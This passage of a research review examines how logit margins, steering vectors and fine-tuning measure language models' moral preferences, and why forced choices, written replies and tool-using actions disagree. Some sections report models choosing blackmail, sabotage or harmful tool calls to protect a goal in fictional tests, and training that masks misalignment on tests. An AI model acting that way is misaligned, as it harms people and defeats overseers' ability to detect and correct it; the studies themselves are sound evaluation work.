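| Authority | 22.1 | 30.4 | 25.4 | +2.50 |
| Purity | 24.7 | 30.6 | 26.3 | +2.15 |

The push from steering raised all three binding foundations by about the same amount and lowered the other two. Steering in either direction also pulled high scores down and low scores up, which flattened the profile, and this effect was larger than the push for every foundation. The steered model may distinguish less between the questions.

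Flattening can even look like an improvement. Andersen and Dichas measured how far each profile lay from the Norwegian average, allowing for how much people vary. Gemma's squared distance was 5.42 before steering and 1.87 after steering toward betrayal. Someone who saw only the distance might wrongly conclude that steering toward betrayal had made the model's values more Norwegian.

In the two Qwen models, the loyalty vector erased nearly all differences between foundations. This was a weak trial of activation steering, though, because it used one pair of sentences and one fixed layer, and Andersen and Dichas chose the steering strength on another model that had failed their attention check. The results are a reason to check every foundation, but they don't prove that prompts are always more selective.

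### Related and opposed values

Zero off-target shift may be the wrong goal, since human values are connected. In Schwartz's theory they form a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors have the same arrangement, using a version of the circle with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. The predicted similarity of two values is the cosine of the angle between them: 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart and −1 for opposites.

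For every value, they collected questions with one answer that expressed it and one that was neutral about it. They then built vectors with seven methods. Four derive the vector from differences between activations, as CAA does. The other three adjust it to make the model prefer the desired answer. The table gives the rank correlation between the vectors' similarities and the predicted ones, along with the gain in how often the model chose the answer that expressed the target value:

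| Methods | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B base | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B base | Gain, Qwen (points) | Gain, Llama (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Based on activation differences | 0.27 to 0.51 | 0.31 to 0.50 | 9.4 to 11.7 | 6.6 to 19.9 |
| Optimised for the answer | 0.03 to 0.12 | −0.05 to 0.11 | 5.5 to 9.6 | 6.0 to 7.5 |

In Qwen, one optimised vector raised its target value about as much as two of the difference-based ones did, although its layout bore little relation to the circle. The gain on the target value is therefore a poor guide to how other values change. The correlations for CAA were 0.44 to 0.53 with fresh examples and reworded questions, but CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen. The published p-values, some below 10⁻¹³, overstate the certainty because they treat 190 pairs as independent when all the pairs come from the same 20 vectors.

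Abootorabi and colleagues next steered toward each value and measured the change in how often the model chose the answers expressing the other 19. With difference-based methods, nearby values tended to gain more than distant ones. With optimised vectors this ordering was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama.

They describe the good vectors as lifting compatible values and suppressing opposed ones, but the scores show only relative changes. Before scoring, they subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average change. Suppose a benevolence vector raises universalism by 12 points, achievement by 8 and power by 4. Subtracting only the vector's average of 8 turns these changes into +4, 0 and −4. Power now seems to have fallen, although the model chose power answers more often than it did without the vector.

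This also explains how Abootorabi and colleagues' result can be consistent with Xu and Sun's. Abootorabi and colleagues removed the direction common to all 20 vectors before comparing them. What remains can follow the theory's layout even if it is a small part of each vector. Steering with the original vector also adds the common part, which may be large because every vector contrasts an answer that expresses a value with one that doesn't.

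The evidence for moral foundations is weaker. On both base models, difference-based vectors were more similar within the individualizing and binding families than between them, but the average cosines differed by only 0.04 to 0.10. Yu and colleagues found that fairness lay closer to authority than to care in 12 of 14 models, although fairness is usually grouped with care. The spillover from a vector may therefore not follow the usual families.

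### Reading the whole profile

A steering study should report the shift for every foundation and for the control vignettes that only breach a convention. For a vector meant to lower authority judgments, these invented profiles, in nats, would have different meanings:

| Authority | Loyalty | Care | Controls | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.8 | −1.9 | The model became more lenient in general, or leans toward "acceptable" |
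| −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.8 | 0.0 | Moral condemnation weakened across the board |
| −2.0 | −1.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Concern for group and hierarchy weakened together |
| −2.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Concern for authority weakened |

The harm account of morality would predict the second profile if steering reduced how much harm the model perceives. The controls are an imperfect baseline here, because someone who cares less about authority may also mind less when people break with custom.

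Human data offer a rough guide to how much spillover is normal. Among the 1,282 Norwegians, loyalty scores correlated at 0.67 with authority, 0.64 with purity, 0.37 with care and 0.30 with fairness. The reversible push in Gemma raised loyalty by 0.51 human standard deviations. A person that far above average on loyalty would typically be 0.34 above average on authority and 0.19 above average on care. Gemma rose by 0.56 on authority, more than the human pattern suggests, and fell by 0.35 on care, where the human pattern suggests a rise. Only large departures like these are informative, because differences between people don't show what happens when one person becomes more loyal, and a habit of giving high ratings probably inflates the correlations.

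A profile from one vector still can't show that the vector is specific to its named value. A care vector may raise care most only because care is the easiest foundation to move, as it was in Yu and colleagues' Llama model. Steering with vectors for the other foundations helps rule this out. If the care vector is specific to care, it should raise care more than any of the other vectors do.

Comparing shifts between two sets of vignettes takes more items than measuring the shift in one. If shifts have a standard deviation of 1 nat across vignettes, the difference between the mean shifts of 17 authority vignettes and 16 controls has a standard error of about 0.35 nats. A vector that lowers authority by half a nat more than the controls would be hard to tell from one that lowers both equally.

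## What a shift means after training

Fine-tuning produces a new model, which may differ from the old one in how it formats answers, when it refuses, how confident it is and what it values. A margin shift between the two models combines all of these changes. Researchers can't check the shift by switching the change off, reversing it or halving its strength, as they can with a steering vector.

### Several changes at once

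The format problem is worst when training starts from a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to follow instructions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave three base models survey questions with numbered options and took the option number with the highest logit as the answer. Every model picked option 1 on at least 94.9% of the questions. Liu and colleagues concluded that these answers could not be read as value preferences and left the base models out of their analysis.

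Asking each question in both orders would not have shown whether training changed the model's values or only taught it to answer with option numbers. A model that gives option 1 the same score whatever text it contains has a balanced margin of zero. If training teaches the model to use option numbers and the margin rises to 3 nats, this would look like a new value even if the model's ordinary text already leaned the same way before training.

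Training can also change a model's refusals and confidence. A model that has learned to decline contested questions has a lower answer mass on them. When Liu and colleagues trained models with DPO, the models became confident in their answers regardless of the mix of opinions in the training data. These changes make measurement invariance harder to assume after training than after steering, because the original and trained models may interpret the question differently.

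### Stances in written answers

One way around the format problem is to score the text that models write instead of their logits. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did this in *Value Drifts*, which let them score base models too. They compiled 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five replies to each question at many points during training. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each reply supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 replies by hand, and agreement with GPT-4o was 92%.

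In a study of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, supervised fine-tuning changed stances early and sometimes by a lot. WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share of Llama-3-3B's replies on immigration by 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of everyday tasks, raised the neutral share by only 0.01 but the supportive share by 0.15. These changes resemble the training data, in which 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

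It is less clear whether the first model acquired a neutral value or a habit of hedging, since the WildChat replies come from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. Scoring the model's written answers avoids the problem of option numbers, but a refusal and a moderate opinion can still get the same score.

Bhatia and colleagues then continued training with three preference methods. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF. SimPO resembles DPO but drops the comparison with the original model, and instead requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed amount. With UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, the supportive share changed as follows:

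| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues call the effect of preference training minimal. That fits many of these numbers, but SimPO's 0.27 is larger than the 0.15 they reported for Alpaca as evidence that supervised fine-tuning matters. The DPO column also understates DPO's effect, because DPO moved 0.10 to 0.13 out of the neutral category on each topic, and most of that went to opposition on immigration and climate change.

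They think the effects are small because the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets usually take the same stance and differ in style, such as tone or length. To test this, they had a model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts. When they trained Llama-3-3B to prefer the supportive ones, the supportive share on immigration rose by 0.53 with DPO and 0.15 with SimPO, but did not change with PPO, which penalises departures from the starting model. Training with DPO to prefer the opposing responses moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. Preference training can therefore change stances considerably if the pairs differ in stance. When they don't, a margin shift more likely reflects style, format or confidence.

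### Controlled mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues measured logits and controlled which opinions the training data contained. They used US survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They reworded some questions 25 times each and built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching one group ran from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They first trained all models with supervised fine-tuning, then trained some further with DPO, GRPO or both. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training reinforces those that score above the average for that prompt.

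Liu and colleagues' agreement score is the number of answers that match one group, divided by the number that match either group, so 0.5 means no lean. On questions whose rewordings were in the training data, all five sequences of training methods made the models' answers more lopsided toward the majority than the data were. Counting only the top option can create this effect by itself. A model that learned odds of 70 to 30 on every question would pick the majority answer every time and score 1. But the effect remained when they used the full probabilities. It was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering, and agreement then roughly followed the mix in the data.

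The lean moved in the same direction on questions that had no reworded version in the training data, but it moved less and levelled off once the data were more lopsided than about 70 to 30. This shift is better evidence of a general preference than the shift on familiar questions, which a model could produce by remembering the answers.

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO also differed in how easily they removed a preference. Liu and colleagues first produced 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. A second round of supervised fine-tuning brought every version back to 0.5 when the new data were close to balanced. When the second round used DPO instead, balanced data left the models near their starting points, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing answers.

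The two training objectives suggest why. Suppose a share q of the examples for a question favours answer A and the rest favour B. If training runs until it can improve no further on that question, then

supervised fine-tuning: margin after = log(q / (1 − q))

DPO: margin shift = (1/β) · log(q / (1 − q))

Here β is a setting that controls how closely DPO keeps the model to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning determines where the margin ends up, while DPO determines how far it moves. For a model that starts at 3 nats in favour of A, with β at 0.1, the formulas give:

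| Share of examples favouring A | Margin after supervised fine-tuning | Margin after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| 45% | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| 30% | −0.8 | −5.5 |

Real training stops short of these values, and the formulas don't explain why supervised fine-tuning also amplified the majority. But they show that the same opinions in the data can produce very different margin shifts depending on the method. A larger shift after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that the model learned the value more thoroughly from DPO. The formulas are also consistent with Bhatia and colleagues' explanation for common preference data. If the preferred response is no more likely to be supportive than opposing, q is close to one half and DPO should change the stance little.

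Two models with similar scores can also differ in how firmly they hold a preference. Among models that leaned Democratic after two stages of training, steering toward Republican answers flipped 30% of answers in those that were neutral after the first stage and 8% in those that leaned Democratic by then. Some of this gap may come from different starting margins, since Liu and colleagues counted any agreement score above 0.6 as Democratic. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the same alignment fine-tuning can lead to different values, depending on which documents about its intended behaviour a model trained on beforehand.

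### How far a trained shift travels

A reproducible shift in log probability can still have little effect on what a model says. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) followed such shifts from the logits to sampled answers. Their main experiments concern favourite animals, not morals, but the measurement problems are the same.

In these experiments, a small student model generates lists of invented syllables or numbers. A judge model, instructed or trained to love one animal, scores each list by the probability it assigns to that list. GRPO then trains the student toward the lists with higher scores. The student receives no text from the judge, and the lists may not include the animals' names.

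Kim and Choi trained the students in pairs that started from the same weights but had judges that favored different animals, such as sloths and lemurs. For this pair, the preference margin was the log probability of "sloth" minus that of "lemur", averaged over 40 items. They defined transfer as half the difference between the two students' changes in this margin, and found it in 18 of 46 settings, with sizes from about 0.01 to 0.08 nats.

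The second student was needed to separate the effect of the judge's preference from changes that both students shared. In one setting with Llama, the student with the sloth-loving judge moved 0.59 nats toward lemurs. A before-and-after comparison of that student alone would suggest that the judge had taught it the opposite of the judge's preference. But the student with the lemur-loving judge moved 0.77 nats toward lemurs, so the judges' preferences made a difference of 0.09 nats in the expected direction, which is half the gap between the students. The rest of the change was common to both, and in most settings the two students moved the same way. When Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward that differed between the judges, the transfer disappeared in both settings they tested, although the students changed as much overall.

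Few of these shifts were visible in sampled answers. Kim and Choi tested sampled choices in 12 settings and found changes in two, of about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points. Neither change is statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and one was in a setting that was not among the 18 that showed transfer. This is only weak evidence that the shifts don't affect sampled answers, because a shift of 0.035 nats on an evenly balanced question changes the probability by only 0.9 percentage points.

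Whether the choice changed also depended on which form of the answer the shift reached. One setting had twice as much transfer as another but showed no change in choice. In the setting where the choice changed, the shift had reached the capitalised singular, such as "Warbler", the form a direct answer uses. In the setting with more transfer, it had not, and the lowercase form had moved the opposite way. A margin that scores only one form of an answer can therefore miss a shift or exaggerate it.

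Forced choices between the two animals did worse, because the direction of the result often reversed when the animals swapped places in the question. Kim and Choi therefore did not use them to judge individual pairs of students in the animal experiments. When the shifts in the two orders have opposite signs, training changed the position bias more than it changed the preference.

Kim and Choi also used judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers, with 40 pairs of students in each of 12 settings. In six settings, the way students described their own manner had shifted at the end of training, but in two of those six the shift went against the judge's preference. The choice implied by the students' scores never moved more than one percentage point toward the judge's preference.

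### Training the margin itself

A researcher can also train a model to have a chosen logit margin, and then check whether the test recovers it. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, did this with investment choices. Each question offers portfolios A and B, with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They assume that a portfolio's value to the model is

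V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where β measures aversion to risk (it is unrelated to the β in DPO). They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that

logit of A − logit of B = κ · (V of A − V of B)

with κ as a scale factor. Take a choice between A, which returns 6% with a standard deviation of 15%, and B, which returns 8% with a standard deviation of 35%. With β at 0.0001, B is worth 1.9 more than A. With β at 0.0045, A is worth 2.6 more than B. The same training method can therefore produce opposite choices on this question.

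Training only to match the margins could leave the model biased toward one answer letter, so Buchanan and Foster added penalties to the training objective. One applies when two identical portfolios get different scores, and another when swapping the portfolios does not reverse the margin. Others apply when the model puts probability on answers that aren't permitted, or when adding a clearly worse third option changes the odds between A and B.

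On questions that were not in the training data, the recovered values of β were close to the targets:

| Target β | Recovered β | Recovered κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 1.00 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.72 |

This is a useful check on the instrument. If a model's margins follow a simple preference, balanced margins can recover that preference from new questions. The estimate of β is a ratio of two slopes, the margin's response to risk and its response to return. Like the tipping point in Mráz and Shenk's test, it stays the same if every margin doubles. A moral test could use the same idea to estimate, for example, how much harm a model accepts to avoid a given act of disloyalty.

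A model can recover the correct β and still have a letter bias. An earlier version of the low-risk-aversion model, trained without the extra penalties, also recovered its target of 0.0001. But on identical portfolios, its preference for one letter was equivalent on average to a split of about 70 to 30. The split was almost even in the newer version, but that version also had more training data and a different scale, so the penalties may not explain the whole improvement.

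The experiment also shows that developers can train the score directly. The training objective rewards the right gap between the logits for "A" and "B", which is the same gap the test measures. Buchanan and Foster describe the result as installing a risk attitude, which is fair within their portfolio questions, but it doesn't establish that the model would give a worried retiree more cautious advice.

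Work on Anthropic's Claude models shows how much a test score can differ from wider behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) measured what models did rather than their logits. In fictional situations where Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well lowered the rate to 15%. Training it on better responses, which discussed the ethical reasons for the choice, lowered the rate to about 3%.

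Training on these test-like situations did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. They got the same improvement on the test with 3 million tokens, instead of as many as 85 million, by training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better on the audits.

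The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the final step, which was to rewrite the responses to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's intended values, the misalignment rate was 19%. So training data that don't resemble the test don't guarantee a broader change, but they make a good test result more informative.

### Building a sound comparison

The most useful addition to a before-and-after study is a control model. It starts from the same weights as the main model and trains for the same number of steps on neutral questions in the same format. Suppose the average margin in favour of care is as follows (the numbers are invented):

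| Model | Margin, in nats |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 |
| After training on neutral questions | 1.4 |
| After training on questions about care | 1.9 |

The simple before-and-after shift is 1.7 nats. But 1.2 of these also appear after training on neutral questions, which leaves 0.5 for the content about care. The starting margin cancels in this calculation:

(1.9 − 0.2) − (1.4 − 0.2) = 1.9 − 1.4

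A study therefore doesn't need a score for a base model that can't use the answer format. Liu and colleagues' comparison of models trained on different mixes of opinion works the same way.

The subtraction assumes that learning the format adds the same amount to both models' margins. To check whether the main model only became more confident, the researcher can fit the same line as for steering, with the control model's margins in place of the "before" margins.

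The neutral data should match the main data in length, answer labels and the share of answers that are "true" or "A". If 80% of the care examples have the answer "true" and only half of the neutral ones do, the difference between the models includes a tendency to answer "true". Neutral data from a different source could also introduce that source's values into the model. When Liu and colleagues trained small models on a larger model's answers to mathematics and common-sense questions, the small models picked up the larger model's political and religious leanings. Having the same model or the same people write both datasets reduces this risk.

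A model trained toward the opposite value is another good control. Kim and Choi use such pairs, and the difference between the two models is roughly twice the effect of training one. A control trained on neutral data can show which of the two models shifted, which this difference can't.

Each comparison also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because two runs on the same data can end up with different margins. Adding vignettes doesn't reduce this variation. If the average margin varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, the difference between one main run and one control run has a standard error of 0.42, and an effect of 0.5 nats would be hard to tell from chance. Five runs of each kind reduce the standard error to 0.19. Smaller effects need more runs. Kim and Choi used between 8 and 28 pairs per setting in their animal experiments.

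The test items should differ from the training data in content as well as wording. The gap between Liu and colleagues' two sets of questions shows that rewording a question does not make it new. For a moral test, it is safer to leave whole kinds of act out of training, such as every example about disobeying a parent. The classic vignettes have been public since 2015, so researchers should also search the training data for them.

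Finally, at least one test should use a format that the training did not. A model trained on A-or-B questions could label statements about single acts as true or false, complete a sentence in words, or advise a user. If the shift appears only in the A-or-B questions, the simplest explanation is that the model learned how to answer questions of that kind. The model may also be bad at the new format, so the researcher should include some neutral questions with known answers. If the model gets those right and its moral answers still match the control model's, the training probably didn't change how it judges acts in that format.

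## Why forced choices and free text disagree

A logit test scores a single token, but users read whole replies, and some give the model tools to act with. A margin can fail to predict what they see in three ways. The model may write a different answer from the one its first-token score favours, even on the same prompt. It may pick one side when forced to choose, but take another position when it can answer the same question freely. Or it may state a choice in conversation and act differently in a task.

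### When the first token is not the answer

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared first-token scores with written answers in six chat models. They asked 414 survey questions about public issues, each with its options in ten different orders, and recorded the option letter with the highest first-token probability. They then let the model write its reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option chosen in the reply. The two answers differed 66.2% of the time in the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters) and 13.3% of the time in the largest (70 billion).

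Refusals caused much of the mismatch. The smallest Llama 2 model refused about half of the survey questions, but its first-token scores still ranked the options. It also refused every question in the moral scenarios section of MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A logit test would have produced a margin for each of those questions, although a user would have seen only refusals.

Other mismatches came from the way models begin a reply. In a second paper, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2 always began with a space and that Gemma-7B usually repeated "Answer:" before giving a letter. Reading the second or third token instead made the scores only slightly more robust. Examples in the prompt can also distort the score. When the prompt for the largest Llama 2 model contained a sample question with "Answer: C", its first-token score favoured C about 85% of the time,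 compared with 32% when it was instructed to start with a letter, though its written answers were spread more evenly.

A first-token margin describes only the replies that begin with a bare answer. In an invented example, a model opens with an answer letter 5% of the time and with a phrase such as "Sure" the rest of the time. It chooses "wrong" in 80% of its direct answers but in only 30% of those that follow a preamble. The first-token margin is log 4, or 1.4 nats toward "wrong". Across all replies, the model chooses "wrong" 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 32.5% of the time, a margin of −0.7 nats. If steering made direct answers more common, the written verdicts would shift toward "wrong" while the first-token margin stayed the same.

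Knowledge tests have an answer key, so they give some indication of which answer to trust. On MMLU, Gemma-7B scored 50.8% by its written answers and 30.2% by its first tokens. Its written answers also changed less when Wang and colleagues reordered the options. In the two models whose written answers and first tokens disagreed more than 50% of the time, written answers showed less letter bias than even statistically corrected first-token scores. But in Mistral-7B, where they disagreed only 10.2% of the time, the two methods were about equally robust and accurate.

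Newer models follow format instructions much better, as the high answer masses in Wasson and colleagues' study suggest. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge whether products were relevant to a search, using ten wordings of the instruction. The model wrote a valid label 99.8% of the time. For every wording, accuracy differed by little more than one percentage point depending on whether the model's answer was taken from the label it wrote or from a comparison of the labels' probabilities.

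Even so, the two methods measured different effects of fine-tuning. The spread in accuracy across the ten wordings rose from 1.2 points to 1.4 or 1.7 when measured by the written labels, depending on the training instruction, but went from 1.4 to 1.2 or 1.4 when measured by the probabilities. These differences are too small to support strong conclusions, but they show that the methods aren't interchangeable even when formatting is near-perfect. One possible reason is that the model produces the written label one token at a time, while the forced choice compares the probabilities of complete labels. Models are also unlikely to refuse product searches, so researchers should measure the mismatch rate separately for a moral test.

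### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. A score taken at the first token precedes that reasoning, so it captures at most an initial leaning. Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, which makes the logits usable, but the result then describes the model without reasoning. That result may not hold when reasoning is on, since Huang found that reasoning changed both the position bias and the decisiveness of several models.

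A researcher with access to the logits can instead read the margin after the reasoning, just before the final answer. By then, the model has often written its conclusion, and the margin mostly reflects it. Suppose a model reasons about the same act 100 times. In 70 runs it concludes that the act is wrong, with a final margin of +8 nats, and in the other 30 it concludes the opposite, with a margin of −8. The average margin is 3.2 nats, which corresponds to saying "wrong" 96% of the time. The model actually says it 70% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 0.8 nats. Measuring the model's tendency therefore requires sampling many chains of reasoning and counting their conclusions, which loses most of the speed advantage of using logits.

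Steering can also make a model's reasoning conflict with its answer. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* compares activation steering with a form of weight steering. For the weight steering, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on opposite behaviours, subtracted one set of weight changes from the other, and added the difference to the model. When they steered toward "evilness", activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to direct answers on multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical acts. When the model reasoned first, the exact format had a surprisingly large effect, and activation steering more often left the reasoning in conflict with the final answer. When the two conflict, a shift in the final margin is little evidence of which one the model would act on.

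### Forced answers and open answers

A model that has to pick a side will pick one, even if it would otherwise have declined or proposed something else. Röttger and colleagues raised this problem for political questionnaires in 2024, in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*

Hao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *D2VBench*, let models answer moral dilemmas in free text, using a dataset of 10,000 everyday dilemmas in Chinese. Two judge models match each reply to whichever of four prepared actions fit it, if any. Hao and colleagues examined 100 cases in which a judge had found no match. In 62 of them, the model handed the problem to an institution, for example by calling the police or going to court. In the other 38, it stated moral principles without saying what to do. A forced-choice test would have counted all 100 as support for one of the options.

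Steering studies show how much the format can matter. Gao and colleagues tested published CAA vectors for three behaviours in two Llama 2 chat models, using both two-option questions and open prompts. Three judge models scored each written reply from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median score.

| Behaviour | Model | Shift in multiple-choice margin (nats) | Change in score for written replies |
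|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |

Averaged over the two models, refusal rose by about 3.3 nats on multiple choice but fell by 0.13 in text. Sycophancy fell by 0.48 nats on multiple choice but rose by 1.11 in text. The hallucination results seem to agree across formats, but only the larger model clearly hallucinated more in its written replies.

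After Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, the multiple-choice effects for refusal and hallucination were still 94 to 110% of their original size, so a preference for an answer letter does not explain the refusal result. They also steered twice as strongly for the written replies, so weak steering doesn't explain it either. The open prompts may be part of the problem. One of the three judges recorded essentially no change in refusal, possibly because the prompts left little room for refusals to increase.

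Raj found a similar divide in four newer and older models, after choosing the layers and strengths on two-option questions. A judge model that did not know which replies were steered scored them from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered toward it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

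Sycophancy levels followed the intended order under steering. Steering against refusal made the model refuse less, but steering toward refusal did not make it refuse more. Hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered, which suggests that steering damaged the model rather than controlled hallucination.

The hallucination vectors did work on TruthfulQA, another set of two-option questions, moving answers in the intended direction in seven of eight settings. They therefore transferred better to new questions than to a new answer format. The written test was small, with 24 prompts per behaviour, and Raj discarded 12 of 288 sets of replies because Llama 3.1 failed to finish at least one reply in each. A one-token test would still have produced an ordinary margin for those prompts.

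A vector plausibly affects a single decision and a long reply differently. On a two-option question, it only has to change the result of one comparison. In a reply of several hundred tokens, the model also responds to the prompt and to its own earlier words, which can reinforce the vector's effect or, as in Xu and Sun's experiment with copied internal states, override it.

### From a stated choice to an action

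Jaipersaud and Creager gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 94 fictional scenarios in which it could protect a goal only by doing something harmful, and they changed only how it had to respond. In one format the model chose between two labels, in another it described its next action in a sentence, and in a third it called one of five software tools.

| Form of response | Harmful, as a share of all responses | Responses that took either side | Harmful, as a share of those |
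|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, from logits | 37.5% | 100% | 37.5% |
| One sentence | 47.8% | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Tool call | 73.8% | 86.9% | 84.9% |

The logits suggested that the model would usually refuse, but when it had tools, it usually did the harmful thing. The first column is the product of the last two, which show where the difference arises. The model took a side slightly less often with tools than when it answered in a sentence, but when it took one, it chose the harmful side much more often.

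Jaipersaud and Creager also placed the conflicts in a simulated mailbox, where the model had to find the relevant messages itself. Its harmful-action rate fell to 2.8%, mostly because 84% of the runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, not because the model showed restraint. Among the runs that reached a decision, about one in six was harmful. An agent that never reaches the decision will look harmless, so anyone comparing a margin with an agent's behaviour needs this breakdown.

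Changing only the context, from a bare statement of a conflict to the fictional scenario, shifted the margin by about 7.5 nats toward refusal. Many of the steering effects in this literature are only 1 to 3 nats. The slope was 1.10, which means that confidence changed little. The conflicts also kept much of their order, with a rank correlation of 0.69, so a short forced-choice test could still indicate which conflicts were riskier, even though it was badly wrong about how often the model would choose harm.

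In one setting, the stated choice predicted the action almost perfectly. The model first answered a short forced-choice question with one token, then had to call one of two tools. After a harmful answer, it took the harmful action 98.1% of the time. After a refusal, it did so 3.4% of the time. If w is the probability of the harmful answer, then

probability of a harmful action ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 · w

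However, Jaipersaud and Creager estimated these rates by inserting each answer into the transcript themselves, including answers the model would rarely have chosen. The model still acted on the inserted answers. Like Li and colleagues' seeded survey runs, the experiment therefore shows that the model stays consistent with an answer already in the conversation. It is weaker evidence that the model would act on the same preference if it had not just been asked to state it.

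Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether stated preferences affect how hard a model works. They asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as the survival of 60 giant pandas or of 1,000 people from a given country, and fitted a utility scale to each model's choices. The scales predicted 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. The prompt said that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's ranking.

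Judge models that could not see the promised outcomes preferred the work done for the favoured outcome in 51.2% of comparisons (95% interval 48.7 to 53.6%). A larger gap in utility made no difference, and neither did switching on reasoning, which Zhou and Ackerman tried for the essays. The models could have done better work, because the judges preferred their output in 76.8% of comparisons when the prompt included a plain instruction to try hard. The figure was 61.2% when the prompt called the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled".

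Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of motives. The experiment supports this for effort on writing tasks, but most of the outcomes it compared were good, and a model might do its best for any of them. When the promised outcome was plainly harmful, the writing was worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons against writing from a prompt that named no outcome. A task's consequences can therefore affect a model's performance, though this effect may come from safety training and not from the ranking the choices revealed.

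Stated preferences may also predict some kinds of behaviour better than others. According to Zhou and Ackerman, Slama and colleagues (2026) found that preferences predicted which donations models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Advice and refusals are choices, so they are closer to what a forced-choice test measures. A care score might therefore help predict a model's advice but not how diligently it works for a charity.

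### The case for reading logits

Logits are still useful because they detect changes that text would miss. If fine-tuning moves the margin for a harmful answer from −6 to −3 nats, the probability of that answer rises from 0.2% to 4.7%. A researcher who samples 20 replies each time will probably see no harmful answers before fine-tuning and at most one after. The logits show the change immediately, which is valuable if more training could increase it.

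The logit readings also don't require a judge, and anyone with the same model and prompt can reproduce them. They can provide evidence even when a model declines to answer, although the margin between the options is hard to interpret when the answer mass is low.

A model's probabilities may even contain knowledge that is missing from its answers to direct questions. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested this with English grammar and plausibility. For example, one can test verb agreement by comparing the probabilities of "are" and "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", or by quoting the phrase and asking the model which word is most likely to come next. Across six models and four tasks, the direct comparison nearly always did best. The methods also agreed less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction.

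Hu and Levy's comparison gives moral logit tests only limited support, because for their grammar questions they scored the prompted answers by logits too, comparing "Yes" with "No" or "1" with "2". Most forced-choice moral items work the same way, so they belong with the prompted answers, which did worse. Liga and Yu's unfinished sentences are closer to the method that did better, and so are the log probabilities that Song and colleagues computed for replies to everyday queries. Those log probabilities did not match the models' questionnaire answers.

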